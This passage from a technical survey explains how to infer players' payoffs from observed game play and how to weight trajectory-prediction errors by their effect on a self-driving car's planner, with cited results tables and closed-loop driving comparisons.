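The thief's equation gives $R_A = 4R_B$. Substituting this into the guard's equation gives $R_A = 3.70$ and $R_B = 0.92$. Someone who only counted break-ins would conclude that the warehouses are equally valuable.

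The derivative is just as unintuitive. Raising $R_A$ by 0.1 raises the guard's share of nights at A by 0.6 percentage points and lowers the thief's share of visits to A by 0.2 points, because the extra guarding deters the thief more than the extra value attracts them. So if the records show fewer break-ins at A than the model predicts, the thief's part of the gradient raises the estimate of $R_A$.

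Perfectly rational players would reveal less about their payoffs. Whenever $R_A$ is four times $R_B$, the guard is at A 80% of the time in the Nash equilibrium and the thief goes there 20% of the time, so their play reveals the ratio of the two amounts but not their size. We can infer the size from the thief's and the guard's mistakes, because these depend on how much is at stake.

### What the frequencies leave open

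The example has two unknowns because it assumes that a caught thief gains nothing. A payoff matrix with two actions per player has four entries, but there are still only two equations. All the games in the table produce exactly the recorded play.

| Gain at unguarded A | At unguarded B | If caught at A | If caught at B | $\lambda$ | Break-ins at A if the guard is there half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
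| 3.70 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 13.70 | 10.92 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 80% |
| 7.39 | 1.85 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| 5.36 | 1.59 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 92% |

The second row adds 10 to every payoff. Only differences between payoffs enter the equations, so no amount of data on play can reveal such a constant. It doesn't affect the response to a new guarding schedule either.

The third row doubles both the payoffs and $\lambda$. Careless players with a lot at stake behave exactly like careful players with little at stake. The thief again responds to a new guard schedule as in the first game, but responds differently to a new payoff. For example, if a court imposes a fine of 1 for every break-in at A and the guard keeps to the old schedule, the thief's share of visits to A falls from 50% to 27% in the first game and to 38% in the third.

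In the last row, the thief loses 1 if caught at B. This game fits the records as well as the others do, but its prediction differs when the guard's schedule changes.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for recovering the payoffs. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the logarithms give $m+n-2$ linear equations, but the payoff matrix has $mn$ entries. One therefore has to describe the payoffs with few parameters, and the solution is unique exactly when the equations have full rank in those parameters. The warehouse example fails this condition if both players split their time evenly, because the two equations are then the same and show only that the warehouses are equally valuable, not how valuable they are. The problem is worse without the assumption of imperfect play. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in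 Games* points out that a matrix of zeros is compatible with any Nash equilibrium, so it estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit.

Liao and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is known. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) drop that assumption in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* and test the effect of using a wrong value. In simulated games with 10 actions per player, 5 payoff parameters and a true $\lambda$ of 2, they estimated the parameters from 10,000 plays.

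| Method | Error in payoff parameters |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ assumed to be 1 | 0.50 |
| $\lambda$ assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| $\lambda$ assumed to be 4 | 1.04 |
| $\lambda$ estimated | 0.12 |

The true parameters form a vector of length 1, so halving it gives an error of about 0.5 and doubling it an error of about 1, as the scale ambiguity predicts. The method in the last row avoids the ambiguity only if the length of the parameter vector is known in advance, so it replaces an assumption about rationality with one about the size of the payoffs. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated $\lambda$ is wrong by the same factor, though the relative importance of the parameters is still correct. Relative importance is enough for many purposes, but setting a fine requires the actual size of the payoffs.

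### Rock, paper, scissors, poker and cyberattacks

Ling and colleagues tested their 2018 method on three kinds of simulated game. The first was rock, paper, scissors with unequal prizes, where each of the three prizes was a linear function of two observed features. Because the game is symmetric, both players' equations are the same, and a single context gives only two equations for three prizes. Inferring the prizes therefore also requires variation in the features across contexts. With 200 recorded games, training sometimes moved away from the true payoff weights, but with 2,000 it converged reliably. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 games made the predicted strategies much better but did not make the estimated payoff weights any more accurate.

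Poker needs a different representation, because players move in turn with hidden cards. A pure strategy has to specify a move for every situation that might arise, and in a poker game with one card per player and $n$ cards in the deck, each player has $2^{2n}$ pure strategies, or about 67 million with 13 cards. Ling and colleagues instead record the probability of each sequence of a player's own moves, which takes $4n$ numbers, or 52 for the same deck. They prove that, with a suitably adapted entropy term, this gives the same equilibrium as the full matrix of pure strategies. In the experiments, the deck had four cards with unequal chances of being dealt, and the learner estimated those chances from the betting. This is harder than counting the cards, but the betting reflects what the players *believe* about the deck, which may differ from its actual composition.

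In the third game, a defender divides five analysts between two computer networks. Each analyst independently stops an attack with probability 0.5, and the attacker strikes once or twice. The learner recovered what the networks were worth to the attacker from the defender's choices alone. Estimates generally improved with more data, with an exception in one of the two-attack games.

The simulated players followed the quantal response formula with the same $\lambda$ that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the solver and its gradients work, but not whether the method can recover real players' payoffs.

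### Players who are not equally rational

A single $\lambda$ is a crude description of people, and the formula has a known defect. Suppose a commuter values a car, a red bus and a blue bus equally. The formula gives each a probability of one third, but the color of a bus shouldn't matter, so one would expect the car half the time. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, borrow the standard repair from research on consumer choice, the nested logit model. It puts similar options into groups. If option $a$ has utility $U_a$ and belongs to group $k$,

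$$\Pr(a)\;\propto\; e^{U_a/\lambda_k}\Big(\sum_{a'\in k} e^{U_{a'}/\lambda_k}\Big)^{\lambda_k-1}.$$

With $\lambda_k = 1$ for the buses, the car still gets one third. With 0.5 it gets 41%, and as $\lambda_k$ approaches zero it gets one half.

In a game, the same construction gives every decision point its own $\lambda$, which the learner estimates. The model can then represent a player who is careless early on and careful at the end, or one player who is more skilled than the other. Changing the payoffs while keeping a single shared $\lambda$ can't always reproduce these differences. In rock, paper, scissors with unequal prizes, for example, a strong and a weak player use different strategies, but under a shared $\lambda$ they would have to play alike because the game is symmetric.

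The 2019 paper also replaces Newton's method, which solves a large linear system at every step. The new solver alternates between the two players, computing a smoothed best response for each in one pass up and one pass down the game tree. Computing the gradient also means solving a linear system, but Ling and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a second min-max problem, so the same alternating method works. On random games, the new solver was often more than ten times faster, and the speedup grew with the size of the game. For one game with a payoff matrix of over 1.4 million rows and columns, the old solver needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory, while the new one finished in under a minute. In one-card poker, Newton's method took nearly 100 times as long to train a model of similar quality.

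They then used human data from an earlier study. Four cards lie face down in two rows, and the player guesses which row has the higher sum, winning 60 points if right and losing 50 if wrong. Before guessing, the player can pay to turn cards over. The log-loss over a whole game was 1.83 for random choices, 1.42 for a model with one $\lambda$ per stage, and 1.419 for a model whose $\lambda$ also depended on age and education. The fitted values suggest that better-educated people and those in their mid-twenties and thirties choose more rationally, which agrees with the earlier study's findings on who earned most. But including age and education improved the overall fit by only 0.003 and made it worse at the last stage. The game also has no opponent, so it tests the choice model but not the equilibrium.

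### The loss is still a predictive one

In this report's terms, both papers use two-stage learning, because the solver predicts what the players will do and the loss measures how accurate the predictions are. Both papers call their training end-to-end, and the gradient does run through the solver. The training would become decision-focused if $L$ were the learner's own utility, like the defender's utility in the previous section. This change would take little programming, because the gradient formula accepts any loss.

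It would not supply missing information, though. Suppose the warehouse owner hires a consultant who has only the recorded frequencies and will announce a new guarding schedule. If the consultant assumes the first game in the table, the best schedule puts the guard at A about 94% of the time. If the last game is the true one, the guard should be at A only about 84% of the time, and the consultant's schedule raises the expected loss from 1.04 to 1.16. Neither more nights of the same play nor training on the owner's losses would reveal the mistake, because the records contain no response to any other schedule.

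*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves a general version of this. It judges an inferred payoff function for the follower by how much the leader loses when she plans with it and the follower acts on his true payoffs. For some games, no method that observes a single pair of strategies can bring this loss below a fixed level with probability above one half, even with unlimited data.

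They let the leader vary her strategy in order to learn. In the warehouse example, guarding A half the time would distinguish the first game from the last, since the thief would go to A on 80% of nights in one and 92% in the other. In each round, the algorithm picks the strategy whose response should be most informative under the current payoff estimate, then refits the payoffs by maximum likelihood. With $d$ payoff parameters and $K$ rounds, the leader's expected loss falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/K}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better on the hardest games. The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the follower's rationality and the size of the payoffs. In a simulated anti-poaching game, the algorithm matched or beat the alternatives, even though some of them observed equilibrium play directly.

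Bergerault and colleagues evaluate the model by the decision it leads to, but they still fit it by likelihood. The leader's own payoffs don't influence which strategies the algorithm tries, either. The result can therefore be reused if her goals change, but the algorithm may spend rounds on details that her present goal doesn't need. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu et al., 2023) applies a related idea to moving robots. The leader has a short list of hypotheses about the follower's objective and steers so that these hypotheses predict paths for the follower that differ as much as possible. In simulation, this identified the objective faster than random steering.

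### Games that unfold over time

When play changes the state, a choice reflects both its immediate payoff and the value of what comes later. This adds another ambiguity. Suppose each state has an arbitrary number, and in each period we add the current state's number to a firm's payoff and subtract the discounted number of the next state. Over time these adjustments cancel except for the starting state's number, so they change the payoffs without changing any choice.

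Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out how much variation an analyst needs when nothing restricts the payoffs. The records must cover at least two different laws of motion for the state, which remove the ambiguity just described, and also several different rival strategies. With $N$ states and $B$ rival actions, the minimum number of strategies is

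$$\left\lceil\frac{NB-1}{N-1}\right\rceil,$$

which is three for two states and two actions. Neither kind of variation can replace the other.

Meeting the minimum may not be enough. Rival strategies with market entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 satisfy the formula, but they are so similar that they are nearly useless as data. If the variation is ten times smaller, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data to learn the effect of one rival, and about 10,000 times as much to learn the joint effect of two. Liu and Lin studied American Airlines and Southwest on 241 US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so its absences were too rare to reveal much. Even the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest had an interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behavior, and narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as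 much information.

### Inferring an opponent's objective while planning against it

Most encounters on a road are not zero-sum, since both drivers want to avoid a crash. Such general-sum games can have several equilibria. When two cars approach a narrow gap, for example, either may go first, and both outcomes are equilibria under the same payoffs. An observer who assumes the wrong equilibrium may mistake a driver's politeness for a lack of hurry. Finding payoffs that explain given play is in one respect easier than predicting play, because one only has to check that no player would gain by deviating. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) shows that such payoffs can be found in polynomial time if they are described in a suitable form.

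*Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) describes a robot that estimates the other players' objectives while planning its own trajectory. Each player chooses a trajectory that minimizes its cost function, subject to the physics of its vehicle, its own limits and a shared requirement not to collide. The robot knows its own cost function but not, for instance, the speed or lane that the other drivers prefer. At every time step, it takes up to 30 gradient steps to adjust its estimates of these preferences so that the game's equilibrium fits the others' positions over the past second. It then solves the game with the new estimates and carries out the first move of its own plan.

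The gradient again comes from implicit differentiation. When a constraint binds, as when a car is already at its top speed, a small change in the objectives doesn't change the constrained variable. Its derivative is therefore zero, and the method solves the linear system only for the other variables. Finding a global equilibrium is generally intractable, so the solver accepts a local one, where no player can gain by a small deviation.

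Liu and colleagues simulated a car merging onto a busy road, with 100 trials for each number of vehicles. These are the results for seven vehicles:

| Method | Trials' total collisions | Error in objectives | Error in predicted paths | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with all constraints | 1 | 0.46 | 1.89 m | 0.68 s |
| Inference without inequality constraints | 7 | 1.93 | 2.01 m | 0.63 s |
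| Objectives guessed from initial speed and lane | 8 | 2.44 | 8.18 m | 0.03 s |
| Others assumed to keep their speed | 43 | – | 3.07 m | 0.03 s |

Leaving out the inequality constraints made the estimated objectives four times less accurate, but it barely affected the predicted paths and did not clearly worsen the merging car's own costs, though the collisions did differ. (The next section covers which prediction errors matter on the road.) Planning was fast enough for real time only with up to three vehicles, although using a neural network for the first guess cut the time by more than 60%. The other drivers were simulated players of the same kind of game, so the trials don't show how well the method works with people who don't play an equilibrium. In a hardware test, however, a robot did follow a walking person whose destination it had to infer.

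A single best estimate can also be dangerous. A car that has just reached an intersection may be about to go straight or turn left, and its path so far fits both. Maximum likelihood may settle on one without indicating any uncertainty. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead infer a probability distribution over the other driver's goals. One network turns the observed path, and optionally a camera image, into a distribution over hidden variables, and another turns samples from that distribution into possible goals. During training, a game solver computes a path for each goal to compare with the observed one, so no one has to label the drivers' true goals. Once trained, the networks produce samples without solving any games, so the robot can update its beliefs in real time and plan for both a left turn and a straight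 crossing.

At simulated intersections, this led to safer driving than maximum likelihood did, with no loss of efficiency. Images helped most when a car had just appeared. The training objective is still a bound on the likelihood of the observations. The robot uses its own costs only when it plans, so an error about a car it will never meet counts as much in training as an error about a car in its path.

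## Which prediction errors about other road users matter to a self-driving car?

Many self-driving cars use a simpler sequence than the robots at the end of the previous section, which infer what other drivers want. Detection software finds nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, a predictor forecasts where each will go over the next few seconds, and a planner picks a path that avoids the forecast positions. A controller then turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) notes that this design remains popular because engineers can interpret it and check its safety more easily. Teams tend to improve each part in isolation, which makes the predictor a two-stage learner.

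### Two errors of one meter

The usual way to grade a forecast is by its displacement error. If $s_t$ is a road user's true position at step $t$ and $\hat s_t$ the forecast, the average and final displacement errors over $T$ steps are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat s_t - s_t\|,\qquad \text{FDE} = \|\hat s_T - s_T\|.$$

Many predictors give several possible paths for each road user, and benchmarks typically score only the most accurate of six. This is lenient, because a planner has to act before anyone knows which of the six was right.

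Suppose a self-driving car keeps to the center of its lane, and all cars are 1.8 m wide. A car ahead is merging from the next lane, and in three seconds its center will be 1.5 m to the side of the self-driving car's path. The two would overlap, so the self-driving car has to slow down. If the predictor puts the merging car 1 m too far away, at 2.5 m, the predicted gap between the cars is 0.7 m, so the planner keeps the car's speed. If the predictor puts it 1 m too close, the planner still slows the car down. Misplacing a car that has already passed in the opposite direction by 1 m doesn't change the plan either. All three errors add the same amount to the displacement error.

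Researchers compete over much smaller differences than this. Bouzidi and colleagues report that only 8 cm separates the top 20 predictors in the public ranking run by Waymo, a self-driving car company.

### Weighting errors by a planning cost

In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) weight each error by how much the forecast affects planning. They measure this effect with a planning cost, a weighted sum of terms such as distance from the lane center, control effort and closeness to other road users. They avoid using a particular planner because the score would then depend on that planner's peculiarities. They learn the weights in the planning cost from human driving with a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that no small change to the driver's path would have lowered the cost.

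The gradient of this cost with respect to a road user's forecast positions measures how much the cost would change if the forecast moved slightly. If $g_a$ is the size of the gradient for road user $a$, and there are $N$ road users, the planning-informed version of any error measure is

$$\text{PI-Error} = \frac1N\sum_{a} f(a,g)\cdot\text{Error}(\hat s_a, s_a).$$

The function $f$ sets the weight of each prediction error. One option is $f(a,g) = 1 + g_a/\sum_{a'} g_{a'}$, which gives every error a weight of at least 1 and errors about the most influential road users a weight of up to 2.

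Ivanovic and Pavone first tried this on a simulated head-on encounter. Two forecasts of the other vehicle had the same ADE and FDE, but one veered into the car's path and the other away from it. Their gradients were 0.90 and 0.21, and the gradient for the true path was 0.57. The weight in this test was 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's gradient exceeded the true one, so the forecast that veered into the path got a weight of 1.33 and the other a weight of 1. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, but its formula gives 33%.)

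These weights penalize false alarms more heavily, but not missed hazards. The forecast that veered away got no extra weight, although a planner that relied on it would underestimate the danger. In the merging example, the dangerous prediction, 2.5 m, would get no extra weight either.

They then learned a cost from 128 scenes in nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. Minimizing this cost produced paths close to the human drivers' own, and the largest error in each scene averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 m in each direction. Trajectron++, a neural predictor, made its most accurate forecasts for the vehicles that most influenced planning. A leading object detector scored worse when influential objects had to be located more precisely, and its most consequential errors were false detections of vehicles right beside the car. These results are sensible, but none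 of the experiments tested whether predictors with better planning-informed scores lead to better driving.

### Flaws in the learned cost

The metric is only as good as the cost behind it. In the nuScenes cost, the danger from another road user depends only on distance, so an error about a pedestrian counts no more than the same error about a truck, even though a collision with the pedestrian would be much worse. And if the recorded drivers were careless in some situation, the cost would treat their carelessness as correct. (Judging plans by a learned reward raises a more general problem, which the next section covers.)

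The human data also contained little information about the value of forecasts. The learned weight on being close to another road user's current position was 11.9, compared with 0.24 for their forecast position. Adding forecasts to the cost function reduced the errors in reproducing the drivers' paths by only 5 to 7%. One likely reason is that most driving is lane following, where forecasts of other people's movements make little difference.

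The formula has technical limits too. As printed, the forecast term depends only on the road user expected to come closest, so everyone else gets a gradient of zero, including a second pedestrian just behind the first. A gradient also measures only the effect of small changes, and the closeness terms are bell curves, which are flat at the peak as well as in the tails. If the curve is $e^{-d^2/8}$, where $d$ is the distance in meters, the magnitude of the slope is 0.30 at 2 m and 0.02 at 6 m, but 0 at 0 m, where the forecast is a collision.

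### Comparing whole plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, had already tried a more direct approach for object detectors. They compare the plan that follows from the detected objects with the plan that follows from the true ones. Their planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. For each moment in the next four seconds, it gives a probability for every position the car might occupy. The metric, planning KL divergence or PKL, is

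$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big),$$

where $o^*$ are the true objects, $o$ the detected ones and $x_{t+\Delta}$ the car's position after a delay $\Delta$. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it's zero when they are the same.

When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL increased more if the vehicles were close or fast, while the standard nuScenes detection score stayed about the same. They also asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL over the standard score. The researchers had picked scenes in which the two measures disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how often PKL matches human judgment in general. Some workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood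 the task.

Philion and colleagues used gradients only to train the planner, and did not train a detector on PKL. The score also depends on the quality of their planner, whose most likely position was off by 1.27 m on average. Ivanovic and Pavone object that a poor score could therefore be caused by the planner.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) weights whole scenes instead of individual road users. A classifier estimates the probability that a scene is critical. As this probability rises, the score depends more on the variety of the forecasts and less on their accuracy.

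### Training without a gradient from the planner

Because the planning-informed metric is differentiable, one could also train on it, as Ivanovic and Pavone suggested in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021). But real planners often contain hand-written rules with no useful derivative. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, therefore use the planner only to compute weights. They run it once on everybody's recorded path. Then they replace one pedestrian's path with a sample from the predictor, run the planner again and see how much the car's control changes. With $K$ samples, the weight for pedestrian $n$ is

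$$w_n = \max_{k\le K}\big\|\pi(y) - \pi(\hat y_n^k,\, y_{-n})\big\|_1,$$

where $\pi$ is the planner, $y$ the recorded paths, $\hat y_n^k$ the sampled path and $y_{-n}$ the recorded paths of everyone else. The predictor maximizes the weighted log-likelihood $\sum_n w_n \log q(y_n\mid x)$, where $q$ is the probability it gives to the recorded path based on past movements $x$. Training differentiates only this likelihood. A missed hazard gets a large weight here, as a false alarm does, because both change the control.

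McAllister and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drove 200 m along a road with pedestrians on the sidewalks, and some of them crossed. The researchers made crossings more common in the test than in training. The table shows the results of 100 runs for each predictor.

| Training of the predictor | Collisions | Average speed | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 11 | 10.0 m/s | 2.09 m |
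| Matching the correct control only | 14 | 10.5 m/s | 3.48 m |
| Likelihood weighted by the planner's gradient | 4 | 9.5 m/s | 1.98 m |
| Likelihood weighted by average change in control | 7 | 8.9 m/s | 2.29 m |
| Likelihood weighted by largest change in control | 1 | 9.5 m/s | 2.14 m |
| None (samples from the simulator's own pedestrian model) | 2 | 10.5 m/s | 1.58 m |

Weighting by the largest change cut collisions from 11 to 1 and barely affected the forecast error. That drop in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 1 and 4 collisions could easily be.

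Because the weights depend on what the pedestrian did, they also distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose 5% of pedestrians in some situation cross the road, and recorded crossings get three times the weight of other records. The predictor will then learn a crossing probability of $0.15/(0.15+0.95)$, or about 14%. This overestimate makes the car more cautious and could explain part of the drop in collisions and speed.

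### Training through the planner

*DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic et al., 2022) sends gradients through the planner, so it is fully decision-focused. The planner generates candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. Because this choice can change abruptly when the forecast changes slightly, it is replaced during training with a softmax over the candidates' costs. The controller then refines the chosen path by solving a series of simpler problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and implicit differentiation of the last one gives the derivative of the path with respect to the forecast. The training loss is the hindsight cost, which is the planner's cost recomputed with the other vehicles' true paths, and the full method also keeps the ordinary prediction loss.

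The experiments used nuScenes, with three-second forecasts. The system predicted only the path of the vehicle nearest to the self-driving car and used the true paths of all others. The table shows costs relative to a planner that ignores the nearest vehicle, averaged over five training runs and multiplied by 100; lower is better.

| Training of the predictor | ADE | Hindsight cost |
|---|---|---|
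| Ordinary prediction loss | 1.32 m | −1.61 ± 0.05 |
| Weighted by distance from the car | 1.34 m | −1.68 ± 0.04 |
| Weighted by the gradient of the planning cost | 1.43 m | −1.77 ± 0.07 |
| Through the planner, with prediction loss | 1.27 m | −1.86 ± 0.04 |
| Through the planner, without prediction loss | 1.37 m | −1.87 ± 0.04 |
| None (true paths) | 0 | −2.25 |

Training through the planner closed 39% of the gap between ordinary and perfect forecasts, with no loss of accuracy. It's less clear that this training beats Ivanovic and Pavone's gradient weights, because the difference in hindsight cost is about as large as its standard error. The planner's choice among candidate paths did improve more clearly, though.

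Karkus and colleagues also shifted all the prediction targets by 1 m, to simulate an error that a mismatch between two teams' software might cause. After ordinary training, the car planned worse than if it had ignored the other vehicle. Training through the planner corrected much of the shift and brought the hindsight cost back to −1.61, the level of ordinary training without the shift.

In a simulation where the car carried out its plans for 10 seconds, the total cost relative to ignoring the nearest vehicle was 0.87 with ordinary training and −4.37 with training through the planner. The part of the cost that measures closeness to other vehicles was almost the same for both (−8.21 and −8.20). Most of the gain came from staying in the lane. The ordinary predictor sometimes forecast unlikely intrusions with high confidence, which made the car swerve. Training through the planner thus made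 the driving smoother, but these figures don't show that it prevented collisions.

More recent systems use the same basic method with newer predictors. For example, *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a planner that passes gradients to the forecasts, the cost weights and the initial plan.

### Traffic that does not react

In that 10-second simulation, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. PKL also rests on the assumption that others don't react within the planning horizon, and McAllister and colleagues assume that pedestrians don't anticipate the car's movements. On a real road, a driver who sees the car slow down may decide to merge after all. A recording contains only other road users' responses to what the human driver did, much as patrol records contain only poachers' responses to the patrols that took place.

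*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared how well a simulated car drove among traffic that reacted to it when using eight different predictors, from constant speed to large neural networks. The car drove 50 scenarios with each combination of predictor and one of two planners, and received a combined score for safety, speed and smoothness. The researchers trained the predictors on data from the same simulator, so differences between simulated and real traffic can't explain the results.

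ADE on the fixed data set had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, larger errors tended to go with better driving. When Tran and colleagues measured ADE during the simulated drives, smaller errors went with better driving under both planners. By their calculation, switching from fixed data to reactive traffic removed 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving with the simple planner and 70% with the sophisticated one. Counting only errors about road users who might affect the car's plan removed 17% and 12%, respectively. These shares overlap and don't sum to 100%, but they suggest that reweighting errors on recorded data fixes the smaller part of the problem.

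The link between driving and errors measured during the drive has another possible explanation. Bad driving may cause some of the errors by creating situations that are hard to predict.

How fast a predictor runs also mattered. In real time, the sophisticated planner scored 0.75 with the constant-speed forecast, which takes a thousandth of a second, and 0.62 with HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 times as long. When the simulation ran at a thirtieth of real time, giving the planner 30 times as long to compute, the scores were 0.76 and 0.75.

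### Closed-loop tests since 2025

In an open-loop test, a model's outputs are graded on recorded data, while in a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plans and continues from wherever they lead. In 2018, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* reported that two driving models with identical open-loop error could differ greatly in how well they drove.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested several predictors in closed loop on 50 recorded scenes that required interaction, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. They used a simple planner that considers only each road user's most likely path and a contingency planner that prepares for several possible paths and delays committing to one. The best possible score is 1.

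| Predictor | Error, best of six (m) | Score, simple planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True paths | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR, 86% smaller | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Extrapolation from current motion | 1.52 to 2.93 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The most accurate network, Wayformer, didn't lead to the best driving with either planner. With the simple planner, extrapolation alone did as well as the best network. The contingency planner benefited from learned forecasts, but only up to a point, and it did better with the smaller version of MTR than with the full one. The choice of planner made a larger difference than the choice of network. With crude extrapolation, the contingency planner scored as well as the simple planner did with perfect knowledge of the future.

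With 50 scenes, small differences between networks mean little, and under the contingency planner the networks' collision rates ranged only from 2% to 8%, or from one scene to four. The other vehicles again followed their recorded motion. Bouzidi and colleagues chose this setup so that every predictor would face the same traffic. They also found that the simple planner drove worse when forecasts changed abruptly from one moment to the next, whereas Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between the consistency of forecasts and driving performance.

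Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for systems that plan the car's own path. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score. The system with the smallest error, 0.73 m, had the second-worst closed-loop score, while the system with the best score had an error of 0.92 m. An open-loop score that checks the plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight systems. So open-loop tests can be informative if they measure the right thing, though eight systems is a small sample and this result concerns plans, not forecasts of other people. The paper also cites work by Waymo in which open-loop error tracked closed-loop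 failures within one family of models, but not across families.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons for the disagreement. For instance, an open-loop test covers only situations that a human expert encountered, and it often penalizes valid alternatives to the expert's actions.

One response is to train predictors in closed loop as well. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes such training and compares the resulting models with conventionally trained ones at half-second intervals to see where they drift off course. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), however, models that sent gradients back through their own simulated movements had the fewest collisions only at the replanning rate used in training. The suggested reason is that these gradients let a model adjust an early forecast to reach a situation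 that is easy to predict, without learning to correct its errors. Models trained with these gradients blocked also worked at higher replanning rates.

### Road users the planner ignores

All these weights and gradients come from a planner or a cost function, so errors about someone the planner doesn't respond to get little or no weight. This is right for a car behind that is driving away, but a planner may also fail to respond because it is deficient. Suppose a child at the curb has a 5% chance of running into the road. A planner that considers only the most likely path drives on as if the child were certain to stay, and small improvements in the forecast don't change its plan. A predictor trained through this planner therefore gets little training signal about what children at curbs do. If engineers later install a contingency planner, which would slow down for a 5% risk, the predictor will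 give it poor forecasts of that risk. The drug model that ignored hearing loss failed for a similar reason when the goal changed.

Which errors matter also depends on the car's task. Philion and colleagues point out that PKL treats falsely detected pedestrians on the sidewalk as harmless, but a robot taxi has to find its passengers there.

Ignoring prediction errors that don't change the car's control can do immediate harm. McAllister and colleagues trained one predictor only to match the correct control, so it was not penalized for errors that left the control unchanged. It had the most collisions of all the predictors tested, 14 in 100 runs. Most pedestrians in the simulation never affected the car, so this predictor probably learned little about how pedestrians move, and then faced more crossings in the test than it had in training.

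Taking the largest change in control over several samples is meant to prevent this, since a pedestrian who might step out can then get a high weight. But the method works only if at least one sample includes the dangerous path. If the predictor gives a crossing a 10% probability, at least one of ten samples will include it about 65% of the time. If it gives a 1% probability, that happens only about 10% of the time. A pedestrian who stayed on the sidewalk in the recording gets no weight if the predictor gives crossing a probability of zero.

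A more dependable safeguard is to keep some ordinary prediction loss for every road user. When Karkus and colleagues left it out, the average position error rose only from 1.27 to 1.37 m, but the negative log-likelihood of the true paths rose from 0.38 to 8.01. Their planning cost doesn't depend on how widely the forecasts spread, so training did nothing to make the spread accurate. Their planner could tolerate this, but one that weights unlikely paths by their probability would be using badly wrong probabilities.

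## Why can't a human's reward function be learned with the same loss?

Ivanovic and Pavone learned their planning cost from human drivers and then used it to decide which forecast errors matter. Because the score was based on that cost, they could not use the score to detect mistakes in the cost. The same problem arises whenever a planner's model is missing what a person wants.

### The two losses side by side

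Let $V_{P,r}(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in an MDP with transitions $P$ and rewards $r$, and let $\pi_{P,r}$ be the policy that the planner computes for them. Stars mark the truth and hats mark predictions. The decision loss for an environment model is

$$L(\hat P) = V_{P^*,r^*}(\pi_{P^*,r^*}) - V_{P^*,r^*}(\pi_{\hat P,r^*}),$$

and for a reward model it is

$$L(\hat r) = V_{P^*,r^*}(\pi_{P^*,r^*}) - V_{P^*,r^*}(\pi_{P^*,\hat r}).$$

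The formulas differ only in what the planner is given. Both score its policy with the true transitions and the true rewards. In the first formula, the learner doesn't know $P^*$, but the outcomes of the planner's actions follow $P^*$, so records of past events contain information about it. The learner also knows $r^*$, or the records include the rewards. In the second formula, the learner is trying to find $r^*$, and usually nobody has recorded the reward from each event. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) face the same obstacle in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They want to maximize the improvement in true reward but can't do so directly because nobody observes that reward.

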